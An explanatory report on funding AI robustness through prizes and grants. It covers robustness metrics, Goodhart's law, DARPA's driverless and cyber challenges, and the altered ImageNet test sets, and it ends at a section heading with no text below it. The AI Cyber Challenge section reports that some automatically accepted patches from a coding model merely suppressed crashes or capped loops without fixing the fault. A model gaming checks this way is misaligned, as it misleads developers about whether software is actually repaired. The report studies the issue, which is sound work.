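# Using prizes and research funding to improve AI robustness metrics: design choices and track record

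## The proposal to measure AI robustness and pay for progress on it

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs differ from the data its developers trained it on. The inputs may differ by accident, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or by design, as when someone alters an image to fool a classifier. A robustness metric measures this quality as a number, which a government can then pay people to raise. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed such payments as part of a broader plan for governments to measure AI systems and their effects. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic.

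Under the plan, a government funds testbeds, which are fixed collections of data, environments and rules for comparing systems. An environment is a source or condition of data, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. Researchers run a system in several environments and compare its accuracy across them. Policymakers use these comparisons to choose a metric, then offer research funding or hold competitions to improve scores on it. A bill now before the US Senate, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, would write a version of the competitions into law.

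The argument for the proposal starts with governments' lack of information about AI. Companies had put facial recognition, deepfake tools and recommendation systems into wide use before governments understood them, and the usual response, convening experts, was too slow and infrequent. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had no systematic equivalent for AI. Some traits already had a usable measure, but robustness might not, in which case a government would have to pay for the measure before it could pay for progress on it. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments stayed out, companies would fund whatever measurement suited their commercial interests. Measurement would also help governments decide where to spend money. A field with many papers and flat scores may need targeted help, while one with rising scores and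 few researchers may be a good place to spend more.

Their evidence that measurement changes behaviour comes from fairness, not robustness. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response, without being offered a prize. The audit built on a dataset and methods from NIST, the US standards agency, which Whittlestone and Clark take as a sign of what public spending on measurement can make possible. But this is one company's response to bad publicity, and a drop in accuracy from one camera to another may be too hard for the public to grasp to attract similar attention. That is a reason to think robustness needs money even though publicity was enough in this case.

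The proposed pilot projects include competitions to find vulnerabilities in widely deployed vision systems and to evaluate smart industrial robots. Their stated purpose is to make progress easy to measure, so the competitions also serve as the measuring tool.

Whittlestone and Clark also describe a contest that its sponsor gave up, Amazon's annual competition from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items off shelves and stow them. Contestants received $270,000 in prizes in the last year, according to Amazon's *Australian Centre for Robotic Vision from Australia Wins Grand Championship* (2017). That year's rules tested robustness fairly directly. According to a competing team from the University of Bonn, the organisers revealed half of the items only a few minutes before the run, packed everything more densely, and added a final in which the robot had to retrieve what it had itself put away.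 Amazon then retired the contest, and Whittlestone and Clark understand that progress had been slower than the company hoped. This is hard to check because the tougher rules made the 2017 test different from the 2016 one, so the scores aren't comparable. Robots are also hard to evaluate in general, because physical conditions vary between laboratories, experiments are expensive and the hardware breaks. Still, each round gave information about how well robots coped with a real warehouse task, and it is useful for a sponsor to learn that a field is further from its goal than expected.

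### Two kinds of robustness, three ways to score

Whittlestone and Clark give no formula for robustness, and the word covers two rather different problems.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a system and the data it receives in use. Robustness to distribution shift concerns differences that nobody introduced to make the system fail. For example, a model trained to read X-rays from three hospitals might be used in a fourth, with older machines and sicker patients. Researchers measure how much performance drops by collecting data from the new environment and counting errors, or by building harder versions of an existing test, as they have done with the image collection ImageNet.

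An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or created to make a model err, often by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker with complete freedom could replace the image with a different one, so a robustness score means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. A model is robust on an image if its answer stays correct under every change the threat model allows. For most models, nobody can check every change, so testers run the best attacks they know and report the model's accuracy under them. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack may later lower it.

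For the formulas, suppose a testbed has K environments, and let a₁, a₂, … a_K be a system's accuracy in each.

Average accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K) / K

Worst-case accuracy = the smallest of a₁, a₂, … a_K

Gap = average accuracy in familiar environments − average accuracy in new ones

The average and worst case can also be taken over attacks instead of environments. A stricter measure counts an image as correct only if the system withstands every attack on it. If two attacks each fool an otherwise perfect system on a different 10% of the images, its accuracy is 90% under either attack but 80% on the stricter measure.

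In a hypothetical contest, two systems read X-rays. Their developers trained both on data from hospitals 1 to 3, but not hospital 4. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 (new) | Average | Worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 93 | 90 | 62 | 85 | 62 | 30.7 |
| System B | 84 | 83 | 82 | 81 | 82.5 | 81 | 2 |

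A scores 2.5 points higher than B on average accuracy, but B scores 19 points higher on worst-case accuracy, so which team gets the money depends on which metric the rules use.

Each of the three metrics has drawbacks. The plain average counts every hospital equally, and that choice can affect who wins. If hospital 4 supplied more than about a third of the patients, B would also win on an average weighted by patient numbers. Worst-case accuracy doesn't require the organisers to guess such weights, but it ignores three of the four results and depends heavily on which environments they included. It is also noisy. With only 100 X-rays from a hospital, luck commonly moves a score near 80% by four points either way. The gap is useful for diagnosis but is a poor basis for payment, because a system that is right half the time everywhere has a gap of zero, and a team can shrink its gap by making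 its system worse in the familiar hospitals.

### Prizes and grants

Whittlestone and Clark mention "funding or competitions" together, but the two work differently. An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal or comes closest to it. A grant is money that a funder commits before the work is done, on the basis of a proposal. *Prize competitions*, a guide from the US General Services Administration, explains that an agency awarding a grant chooses one organisation and pays it as the work proceeds, while an agency offering a prize pays only the winners, for finished work. Some larger competitions narrow this difference by choosing winners at the end of each phase. Economists call grants a "push" mechanism, because they subsidise research inputs, and prizes a "pull" mechanism, because they reward results.

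The timing of payment determines who loses money when research fails. A grant-maker has already paid for the work, while in a prize competition the entrants have funded it themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) lists this transfer of technical risk as one of the attractions for agencies. *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that an agency can afford ambitious goals when it usually pays only for success. Entrants can together spend far more than the prize is worth. According to Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes, the teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight invested over $100 million. Sponsors call this leverage, but economists also see waste in it, because rival teams duplicate each other's work, keep their findings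 secret, and may together spend more than the winning solution is worth.

University researchers are badly placed to carry that risk. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economics, Williams reports the argument that academics may be able to compete only if other funding or an industry partner covers their costs. A robustness prize meant to attract university entries therefore relies on grants, whether or not its sponsor provides them.

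The grant-maker's position is also better than it looks. In *Grants*, Price (2018) disputes the standard complaint that the government takes nearly all the downside of a grant and little of the upside. Drawing on the US National Institutes of Health, Price argues that failed projects still produce trained people and knowledge of what does not work, and that researchers who need another grant have good reason to deliver on the current one. This seems right for robustness research in particular. A failed defence against attacks is informative if its inventors publish it, and losing contest entrants have less reason to publish than grant recipients do.

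A prize also requires the sponsor to specify far more at the start than a grant does. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law requires the notice of a competition to state the subject, the rules, the purse and how the agency will select the winner. For a robustness prize, that means fixing the environments, the metric and any threat model before anyone competes. The sponsor must also decide whether to pay the first team past a threshold, say 80% worst-case accuracy, or the best team at a deadline. Challenge Works associates thresholds with speed, and deadlines with quality, novelty and harder judging. The sponsor can change the rules midway, but entrants may leave if they come to think the judging is subjective. A grant-maker needs only a worthwhile question and reviewers who can tell a promising proposal from a poor one. Williams finds widespread agreement that prizes cannot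 usually support basic research, because nobody can describe the discovery beforehand. Finding out what a good robustness metric would be is at least partly basic research.

Williams gives two cases in which specifications went wrong. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a quick test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents, use non-invasive samples, and give immediate results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours of training could interpret. Nobody claimed the money, and one analyst blamed the number of requirements. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications the next year, but most of the payment depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, which many observers blamed on the high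 price, and Whirlpool never received the prize. The sales condition saved the utilities from paying for a machine that met the specifications but that too few people wanted, and few robustness contests have a similar condition.

Comparisons of prizes with grants still rest mostly on theory. Challenge Works has delivered over 100 prizes, yet it concedes that only a few studies convincingly show what would have happened without the prize. The usual advice is to use both prizes and grants. Hemel and Ouellette (2013), in *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, suggest that grants may be best where the government has an advantage in evaluating projects. US government spending strongly favors grants. By Price's figures, over $64 billion went to research grants in 2016 and under $0.1 billion to prizes.

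### Goodhart's law

When a government pays for better scores, by prize or by grant, it gives researchers a reason to raise the number in whatever way is easiest. Once people gain from raising a measure, it tends to stop tracking what it stood for. This is Goodhart's law, more familiar as the claim that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from there through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular.

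This can happen in several ways, and the remedies differ. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

Chance is one reason a winning score can overstate a system's quality. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, a score equals true quality plus random noise, so picking the highest score also selects for good luck. Suppose fifty teams enter systems that are all 80% accurate, and the organisers test each on its own random sample of 400 images. The top score will be around 84 or 85% by luck alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also fairly mild, because a sponsor can test the winner again on fresh images to get an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

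A measure can also become unreliable at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so its readings no longer track damage in the worst storms. In the hospital contest, systems that do better in the four test hospitals probably do better elsewhere too, as long as their scores are in the ordinary range. A team that reaches 99.9% may have done so by fitting the quirks of the four hospitals' scanners.

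People can also be mistaken about causes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the automatic scores that developers use to train language models, gives the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better, because length itself doesn't improve an answer.

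The last way is deliberate gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim it. Similarly, an entrant in a robustness contest who gets hold of the test images can train on them and score highly without making the system more robust. Organisers guard against this by testing on held-out data, which they keep from entrants.

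*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. It proves that the danger is greater when large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are more common. In the X-ray contest, under the weak form, a year of entries would improve accuracy in the four test hospitals but not in a fifth. Under the strong form, accuracy in the fifth hospital would fall. The published scores would rise either way, so the organisers would have to test the entries in the fifth hospital to find out which had happened.

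## Government prize competitions and DARPA's public challenges

### Legal authority and the official counts

US federal agencies could run a robustness prize under existing law. The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which President Obama signed on January 4, 2011, allows the head of any agency to offer prizes for innovation that could advance the agency's mission. Bershteyn and VanRoekel's White House memorandum, *Prize Authority in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act*, explained the new power to agencies' lawyers and technology chiefs. The Act's limits are loose. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3719*, a summary of the statute, an agency must have the prize money available before it announces a contest, get its head's approval to award more than $1 million, and give Congress 30 days' notice before offering more than $50 million. Since 2017 agencies have also been able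 to accept contributions from states, companies and nonprofits. Some agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA, have separate prize powers.

Agencies offered $247,000 in prize money under the 2010 Act in fiscal 2011 and over $37 million in fiscal 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. The average competition in fiscal 2018 offered about $592,000, but the median prize was $80,000, so a few large prizes accounted for much of the total.

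CSET has made the most detailed counts of federal prize competitions. In *Federal Prize Competitions*, Crawford and Wulkan (2021) counted 814 competitions from 2010 to 2020 in the archive of Challenge.gov, the government's website for these contests. The prizes totaled about $243 million, roughly 0.02% of federal research and development spending over the period. They classed 71 of the competitions as AI competitions, with $21 million in prizes, more than four-fifths of it from 2018 to 2020.

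For 2024, CSET counted 129 federal competitions, including 27 on AI or cybersecurity worth about $36 million in total. The Defense Department sponsored 19 of the 27 and offered over 90% of the money. According to CSET, the number of contests has grown by nearly 60% and prize money by 520% since 2020. The comparison looks unsound, because the 2020 baseline of 17 contests and $5.8 million matches Crawford and Wulkan's figures for AI alone. If the baseline leaves out cybersecurity and the 2024 figure includes it, real growth was smaller. The difference could be large, since Crawford and Wulkan's AI total for 2016 is only $133,000 and so can't include that year's Cyber Grand Challenge, which had a top prize of $2 million.

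These figures measure the money agencies offered, which may be more than they paid, and exclude the costs of staff, venues and computing. The Challenge.gov archive is also incomplete. The figures don't measure whether the contests improved anything. The Congressional Research Service says that experts have systematically evaluated only a small number of prize competitions, and that awarding a prize isn't enough to establish success.

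We also can't tell from the label "AI" how many of the contests concerned robustness. When Crawford and Wulkan looked for contests on attacks against AI that the government could copy, they chose examples from outside government. One was HackML, a 2020 student contest with $2,250 in prizes, in which entrants had to repair a model deliberately built to misbehave on certain inputs. A closer federal precedent is a series of contests that NIST began in 2018 on differential privacy, a way of protecting individuals in a dataset while keeping the data useful. NIST first asked for concept papers and then tested the methods in a series of short contests, which let it compare rival approaches directly for the first time. This competition produced a measure, as Whittlestone and Clark hoped prize competitions would, but it measured privacy rather than robustness.

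### What economists have measured

The best historical evidence on prizes comes from English farm machinery. From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded cash and medals for new implements at its annual show. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) collected the records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them to British patents. Because the Society announced its prizes a year ahead and varied them between types of machine, the economists could check whether a type attracted more entries and patents in years when it carried more prizes.

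A simple comparison could mislead, because the Society may have offered prizes in areas where inventors were already active. Between 1856 and 1872, however, it rotated the prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Inventors are unlikely to have followed the same cycle without the prizes, so these years come closest to an experiment.

Prizes attracted entrants. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money for a type of machine was associated with 7% more entries, and each extra medal with 12% more. During the rotation, a gold medal was associated with 144% more, but that estimate depends on the analysis's other controls. Doubling the number of cash prizes was associated with 23% more entries, while raising their average value was associated with no increase. The cash was worth about a third of one machine's sale price, and Brunt and colleagues think inventors mainly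 wanted the Society's endorsement, which they could advertise.

The evidence that prizes led to more invention is weaker. Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant link between prizes and patents. In the rotation years, doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents, an extra medal with 8% more, and a gold medal with 12 to 16% more. An extra medal was also associated with 18% more patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention had some value. That estimate is sensitive to whether the analysis also accounts for cash prizes.

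Some inventors may have switched from one type of machine to another, or delayed a patent until the right show. In their 2011 draft, Brunt and colleagues concluded that switching could not explain the increase, but in the abstract of the published version (2012) they accept that it explains part of it.

For robustness, these results favour several modest awards from a respected body over one very large prize. But university laboratories, unlike plough makers, usually can't recover their costs from customers, so a medal alone wouldn't pay for their computing time.

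The Society also had to pay for measurement. Its consulting engineer invented an instrument to record the force needed to pull each plough, and judges tested reapers on working farms during the harvest. By one estimate the trials cost £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and cost was a major reason the Society later held fewer.

A sponsor must also decide how many entrants to admit. Each extra rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which may discourage effort, so many economic models recommend a small field. But more entrants also try more approaches, and one may turn out unusually well. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve algorithm problems in 75 minutes. TopCoder split each group of several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20, gave every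 room the same problems, and ranked people within their room. Some people who signed up did not appear, so rooms working on the same problem differed in size largely by chance. The study covers 9,661 such contests on 645 problems.

Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical 283, but made no detectable difference to the top score overall. On problems that drew on one area of knowledge and had a standard solution, each additional competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points, but on problems that combined several areas, so that the best approach was unclear, each one raised it by about 2 points.

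Robustness research is more like the second type of problem, since nobody knows which approach will work. This favors open entry, but only weakly, because nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people and a 75-minute exercise is a poor guide to research that takes years. Open entry also makes luck a bigger factor, as in the earlier example of fifty equally good teams, so a sponsor that admits everyone needs a larger held-out test to pick the winner.

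### The driverless vehicle races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, has run the best-known government contests. Its driverless vehicle races came closest to testing the robustness of AI systems themselves, because the vehicles had to perceive and cross terrain that their developers had not prepared them for.

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the autonomous vehicle that crossed 142 miles of desert fastest, with a limit of ten hours. No vehicle finished, and the best one covered less than eight miles, so DARPA paid nothing. It raised the prize to $2 million for a second race in 2005, on a different course. Five vehicles finished, and a team from Stanford University won.

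DARPA kept the exact route secret until about two hours before the start, when it gave each team a file of coordinates. Teams could practise in the desert but not on the route, so the route served as a held-out test. The coordinates marked roughly where a vehicle should go, and its sensors and software had to handle whatever it met on the way.

Going from no finishers to five in about 18 months looks like a leap, but the scoring exaggerates the change. A long course with a pass-or-fail result is a severe test, because one serious error anywhere ends the run. Suppose a vehicle has the same chance p of getting through each mile, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing 142 miles is then p multiplied by itself 142 times:

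Chance of finishing = p¹⁴²

A vehicle with a 97% chance of completing each mile finishes the course about once in 75 attempts, while one with a 99.5% chance finishes about half the time. An improvement of 2.5 percentage points per mile could thus turn a field of failures into a field with several finishers. The improvement is still important, because a vehicle that fails every 200 miles is closer to being useful than one that fails every 33. But a pass-or-fail score would show no progress in a field that had improved from 80% to 95% per mile, so a sponsor that wants to track progress should also publish a finer measure, such as distance between failures.

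The races also took place only on desert courses without pedestrians or cross traffic. The result was therefore good evidence of robustness to new desert routes but weak evidence of broader robustness, such as the ability to drive in a city.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested machines that defend software. DARPA invited applications in 2013 and received over a hundred. Three qualifying events reduced the field to seven teams, and the final took place in Las Vegas in August 2016. Each team had built a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds security flaws in other software and repairs them without human help. The seven systems competed for nearly twelve hours, without intervention from their teams, on a closed network that DARPA had built and filled with flaws.

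According to Crawford and Wulkan, referees tested the systems' patches and attacks and gave each system points for demonstrating flaws, keeping its own software secure, and keeping that software available. A system lost points if its patches or firewall rules interrupted the service it was defending. Without that penalty, a team could have secured its software by switching it off. Robustness contests similarly have to count errors on ordinary images, because no attack can change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same answer.

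DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes, not including the venue or the computing equipment. More than half of this money worked like a grant. Before the final, DARPA paid each of the seven finalists $750,000 to build its system, a total of $5.25 million. This reduced the risk for teams that could not have financed years of work themselves.

According to ForAllSecure, which makes the winning system, Mayhem, the Defense Department's technology accelerator later awarded an $8 million contract to bring it into production, and in 2020 the department awarded a further $45 million to deploy it on several of its networks. Together these contracts are worth about six times the prize money. They are better evidence of usefulness outside the contest than the winning score, because the department could have declined to buy, but they don't measure how many flaws Mayhem found or fixed in use. Mayhem also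 built on years of earlier research, so its success isn't due to the contest alone.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA followed up in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with ARPA-H, the federal agency for advanced health research. The task was again to find and repair flaws automatically, but now in real open-source software and using large language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest using the finalists' code and the organisers' records. The group includes members of the winning team and of the company that organised the contest, which gave them unusually good access but also some interest in how the contest is perceived.

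Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the 2024 semifinal. In the final, in August 2025, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 pieces of software and contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on earlier flaws, so that a language model could not have seen the answers during training.

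Systems earned points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that repairs the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct judgement on whether a reported flaw is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers set these values according to how much of a software developer's time each item would save, or waste if it was wrong. The value of the first three fell over time, from full points for an immediate submission to half for one at the last minute. Teams could revise bundles freely until the deadline.

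The organisers then reduced each team's total on a challenge according to its accuracy there. If r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct, the reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit this formula:

Score on a challenge = total points × (1 − (1 − r)⁴)

A team loses almost none of its points if 90% of its submissions are correct, about 6% if 50% are correct, about 13% if 40% are correct, and almost a third if 25% are correct. The penalty is mild enough to let teams try uncertain ideas, but steep for a team that submits guesses in bulk.

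The final scores were far apart:

| Team | Final score | Points lost to inaccuracy | Main trouble during the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | No results on one group of Java challenges |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | Stopped gaining ground after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | Stopped gaining ground after the fourth phase; many wrong patches |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | Many wrong patches |
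| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | Wrong settings for its language-model budget |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | A submission bug that cost most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | A crash in the computer that assigned its tasks |

Team Atlanta beat the runner-up by nearly 80%, but Zhang and colleagues found that system stability accounts for most of the gap, so the margin doesn't measure how much better its methods for finding flaws were. Several systems broke down partway through, while Team Atlanta's scored in every phase. A challenge based on the network tool Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, probably caused two of the breakdowns. The teams uploaded only some of their logs, so these diagnoses are partly guesswork. Accuracy also affected the ranking, and Theori would have finished second without the accuracy penalties.

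To find out how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran standard tools on the same 63 flaws in laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, correctly patched 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only such standard techniques would have placed in the top three.

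Whether this is a fault in the contest depends on what DARPA wanted to know. A buyer needs a system that keeps running, and one that fails on an unusually large program is not robust in the everyday sense. The result is less useful to a research funder, because a low score could come from a bad method or a full disk. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers record enough detail to distinguish these causes and enter baseline systems of their own. The three unscored practice rounds already included in the final were not enough.

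The laboratory tests also exposed a weakness in automatic scoring. Experts who read the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check judged 38% of them to be wrong, compared with 46% for a simpler patching program. Some patches suppressed the crash without fixing the underlying fault, or stopped an endless loop by setting an arbitrary limit on repetitions. This is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law, and organisers of contests with automatic scoring would benefit from having people inspect a sample of the winning entries.

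There is some evidence that the systems' abilities extended beyond the planted flaws. The finalists found 25 real, previously unknown flaws in ten software projects and patched 12 of them. Wider use is harder because the systems cost hundreds of dollars per challenge and ran on large cloud clusters, which few volunteer developers can afford. Much of the systems' ability came from commercial language models, and by early 2026 newer models had become very good at finding and repairing flaws. That makes it difficult to say how much of the progress since 2023 the contest caused.

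Both cyber contests scored the defence of ordinary software, and neither tested whether the AI models inside the competing systems could withstand adversarial examples or distribution shift. DARPA has pursued that question through a research programme, GARD, instead of a public challenge. The organisers of a software contest can plant 63 flaws and report what share a team found, but a neural network has no comparable list of flaws. An attacker can usually keep constructing new adversarial examples, and no single patch removes them.

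Several design choices would still carry over. One corrected a mistake in the AI Cyber Challenge's semifinal, where a team could earn points for a patch only if it had first triggered the flaw itself. This rule held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the triggering inputs found by all the teams. A robustness contest could similarly test each defence against every entrant's attacks, which is a harder test than any single attack and doesn't require defenders to be good attackers. New, handmade test material would also be valuable wherever entrants build on models trained on most of the public internet. Penalising teams for wrong submissions would discourage them from probing the test by trial and error.

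### Are failures rare?

In its 2025 case for more competitions, CSET wrote, "There are rarely failures," arguing that a contest without a winner still establishes a benchmark for the field at modest cost. By this definition almost nothing could count as a failure, so the claim is close to empty. The cost is also modest mainly for the sponsor, since entrants pay their own.

Under a stricter definition of failure, the evidence does not support that claim. DARPA's 2004 race and the Rockefeller Foundation's prize for a diagnostic test both failed if failure means that nobody met the goal, and the official counts don't record how often this happens. If failure means producing nothing beyond what would have appeared anyway, the failure rate is unknown because so few competitions have been properly evaluated. Crawford and Wulkan describe four federal AI competitions with good outcomes, including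 one in which the General Services Administration spent $20,000 on prizes for software that reviews licence agreements and was able to license three working solutions. But they chose these cases as illustrations, and the reports of success come largely from the agencies that ran the competitions. They were also more cautious than CSET was later, warning that competitions can be expensive and don't guarantee a return.

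CSET is right that a contest without a winner can be worthwhile, as the 2004 race was. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, tried the entries in the field, and withheld the medal because none worked well enough. It kept the competition open, and an improved version of one of the rejected machines won the next year. Both sponsors set the same goal again, which gave entrants a reason to fix what had gone wrong. Amazon ended its robot contest after a disappointing year, so the teams had no later round in which to show whether they had learned from it.

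## ImageNet and its altered test sets

Testing the robustness of image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, is far cheaper than running DARPA's desert races, where each vehicle got one run per contest. Researchers train a model on one collection of images and then test it on an altered version of that collection. They usually start with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, such as bananas and scuba divers.

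Five altered versions of ImageNet remain in common use. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a study of how to detect a classifier's mistakes, used four of them, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists the contents of three of them.

| Test set | How its makers built it | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating ImageNet's own procedure | As little as possible |
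| ImageNet-C | Applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's test images at five strengths | Image quality |
| ImageNet-A | Downloaded photographs and kept those that one standard model, ResNet-50, got wrong (7,500 images, 200 classes) | Difficulty for existing models |
| ImageNet-R | Gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes | Style |
| ObjectNet | Photographed objects in odd positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds (50,000 images; 113 of its 313 classes match ImageNet) | Pose, viewpoint and background |

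*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, which are made by modifying existing images, as in ImageNet-C, from natural shifts, which use unmodified images. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and precisely defined, but the shifts a system encounters in use are mostly natural.

ImageNet-A shows how much the construction of a test can affect apparent progress. Its makers selected images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on the set, while among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Later models soon overtook ResNet-50, so a sponsor that paid for higher scores on ImageNet-A would see very large gains, mostly because of how the images were selected.

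### A fresh copy of the same test

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2 to test whether a decade of progress on ImageNet would carry over to new images of the same kind. The researchers collected photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, that were uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers viewed the candidates in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers then chose ten images per class so that workers had selected them about as often as ImageNet's own images.

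Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. By a more lenient measure, which accepts the right answer anywhere in a model's top five guesses, the best model's loss cancelled about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, however. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both tests. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

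New accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point. There is also evidence against the more obvious explanation, that researchers had spent years keeping whatever designs scored well on the same 50,000 images and so fitted their models to those images in particular. Later models had gone through more rounds of this tuning, so if it had caused the drop, their gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one.

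Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to a distribution shift, probably a slight difference in how workers had selected the images. To support this, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they took the images that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they sampled from all images that at least 70% of workers had picked, it was 3.2 points lower. On ImageNetV2 itself, it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet the choice among them moves scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet networks they tested. The experiment could not rule out that tuning had caused a drop of roughly the same number of points in every model.

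The result favours prizes that pay the best entrant over prizes that pay the first to pass a threshold. Depending on how the organisers cleaned their data, a threshold of 75% could be easy or out of reach, but the ranking of the entrants would probably be much the same.

### Effective robustness

Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The model with 76% is slightly more accurate in the new conditions, but it has lost 14 points and the other only 5. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that separates this kind of resilience from general accuracy. Their answer was effective robustness, the accuracy on the shifted test beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

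Effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that standard models usually reach when their ordinary accuracy is x. Researchers estimate it by plotting both accuracies for many standard models and fitting a line through the points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

For example, OpenAI's image model CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Recht's line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness on this test is about 5.7 points. Using Taori and colleagues' line would change this figure slightly, because they fit it on a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100%.

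High effective robustness doesn't guarantee a useful model. One of the tests Taori and colleagues used took short runs of nearly identical video frames and counted a model's worst answer in each run. On this test, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by 8.5 points on average, because it lowered accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for positive relative robustness, meaning that applying a technique to a model raises its accuracy on the shifted test.

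"Effective robustness" doesn't have a single agreed meaning. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for accuracy on the shifted test set divided by ordinary accuracy, and notes that the two definitions can disagree. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet and the best model in Recht's study both lie close to the line, but AlexNet keeps 78% of its ordinary accuracy and the best model keeps 87%, which looks like a clear improvement in robustness.

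### Few methods beat the line

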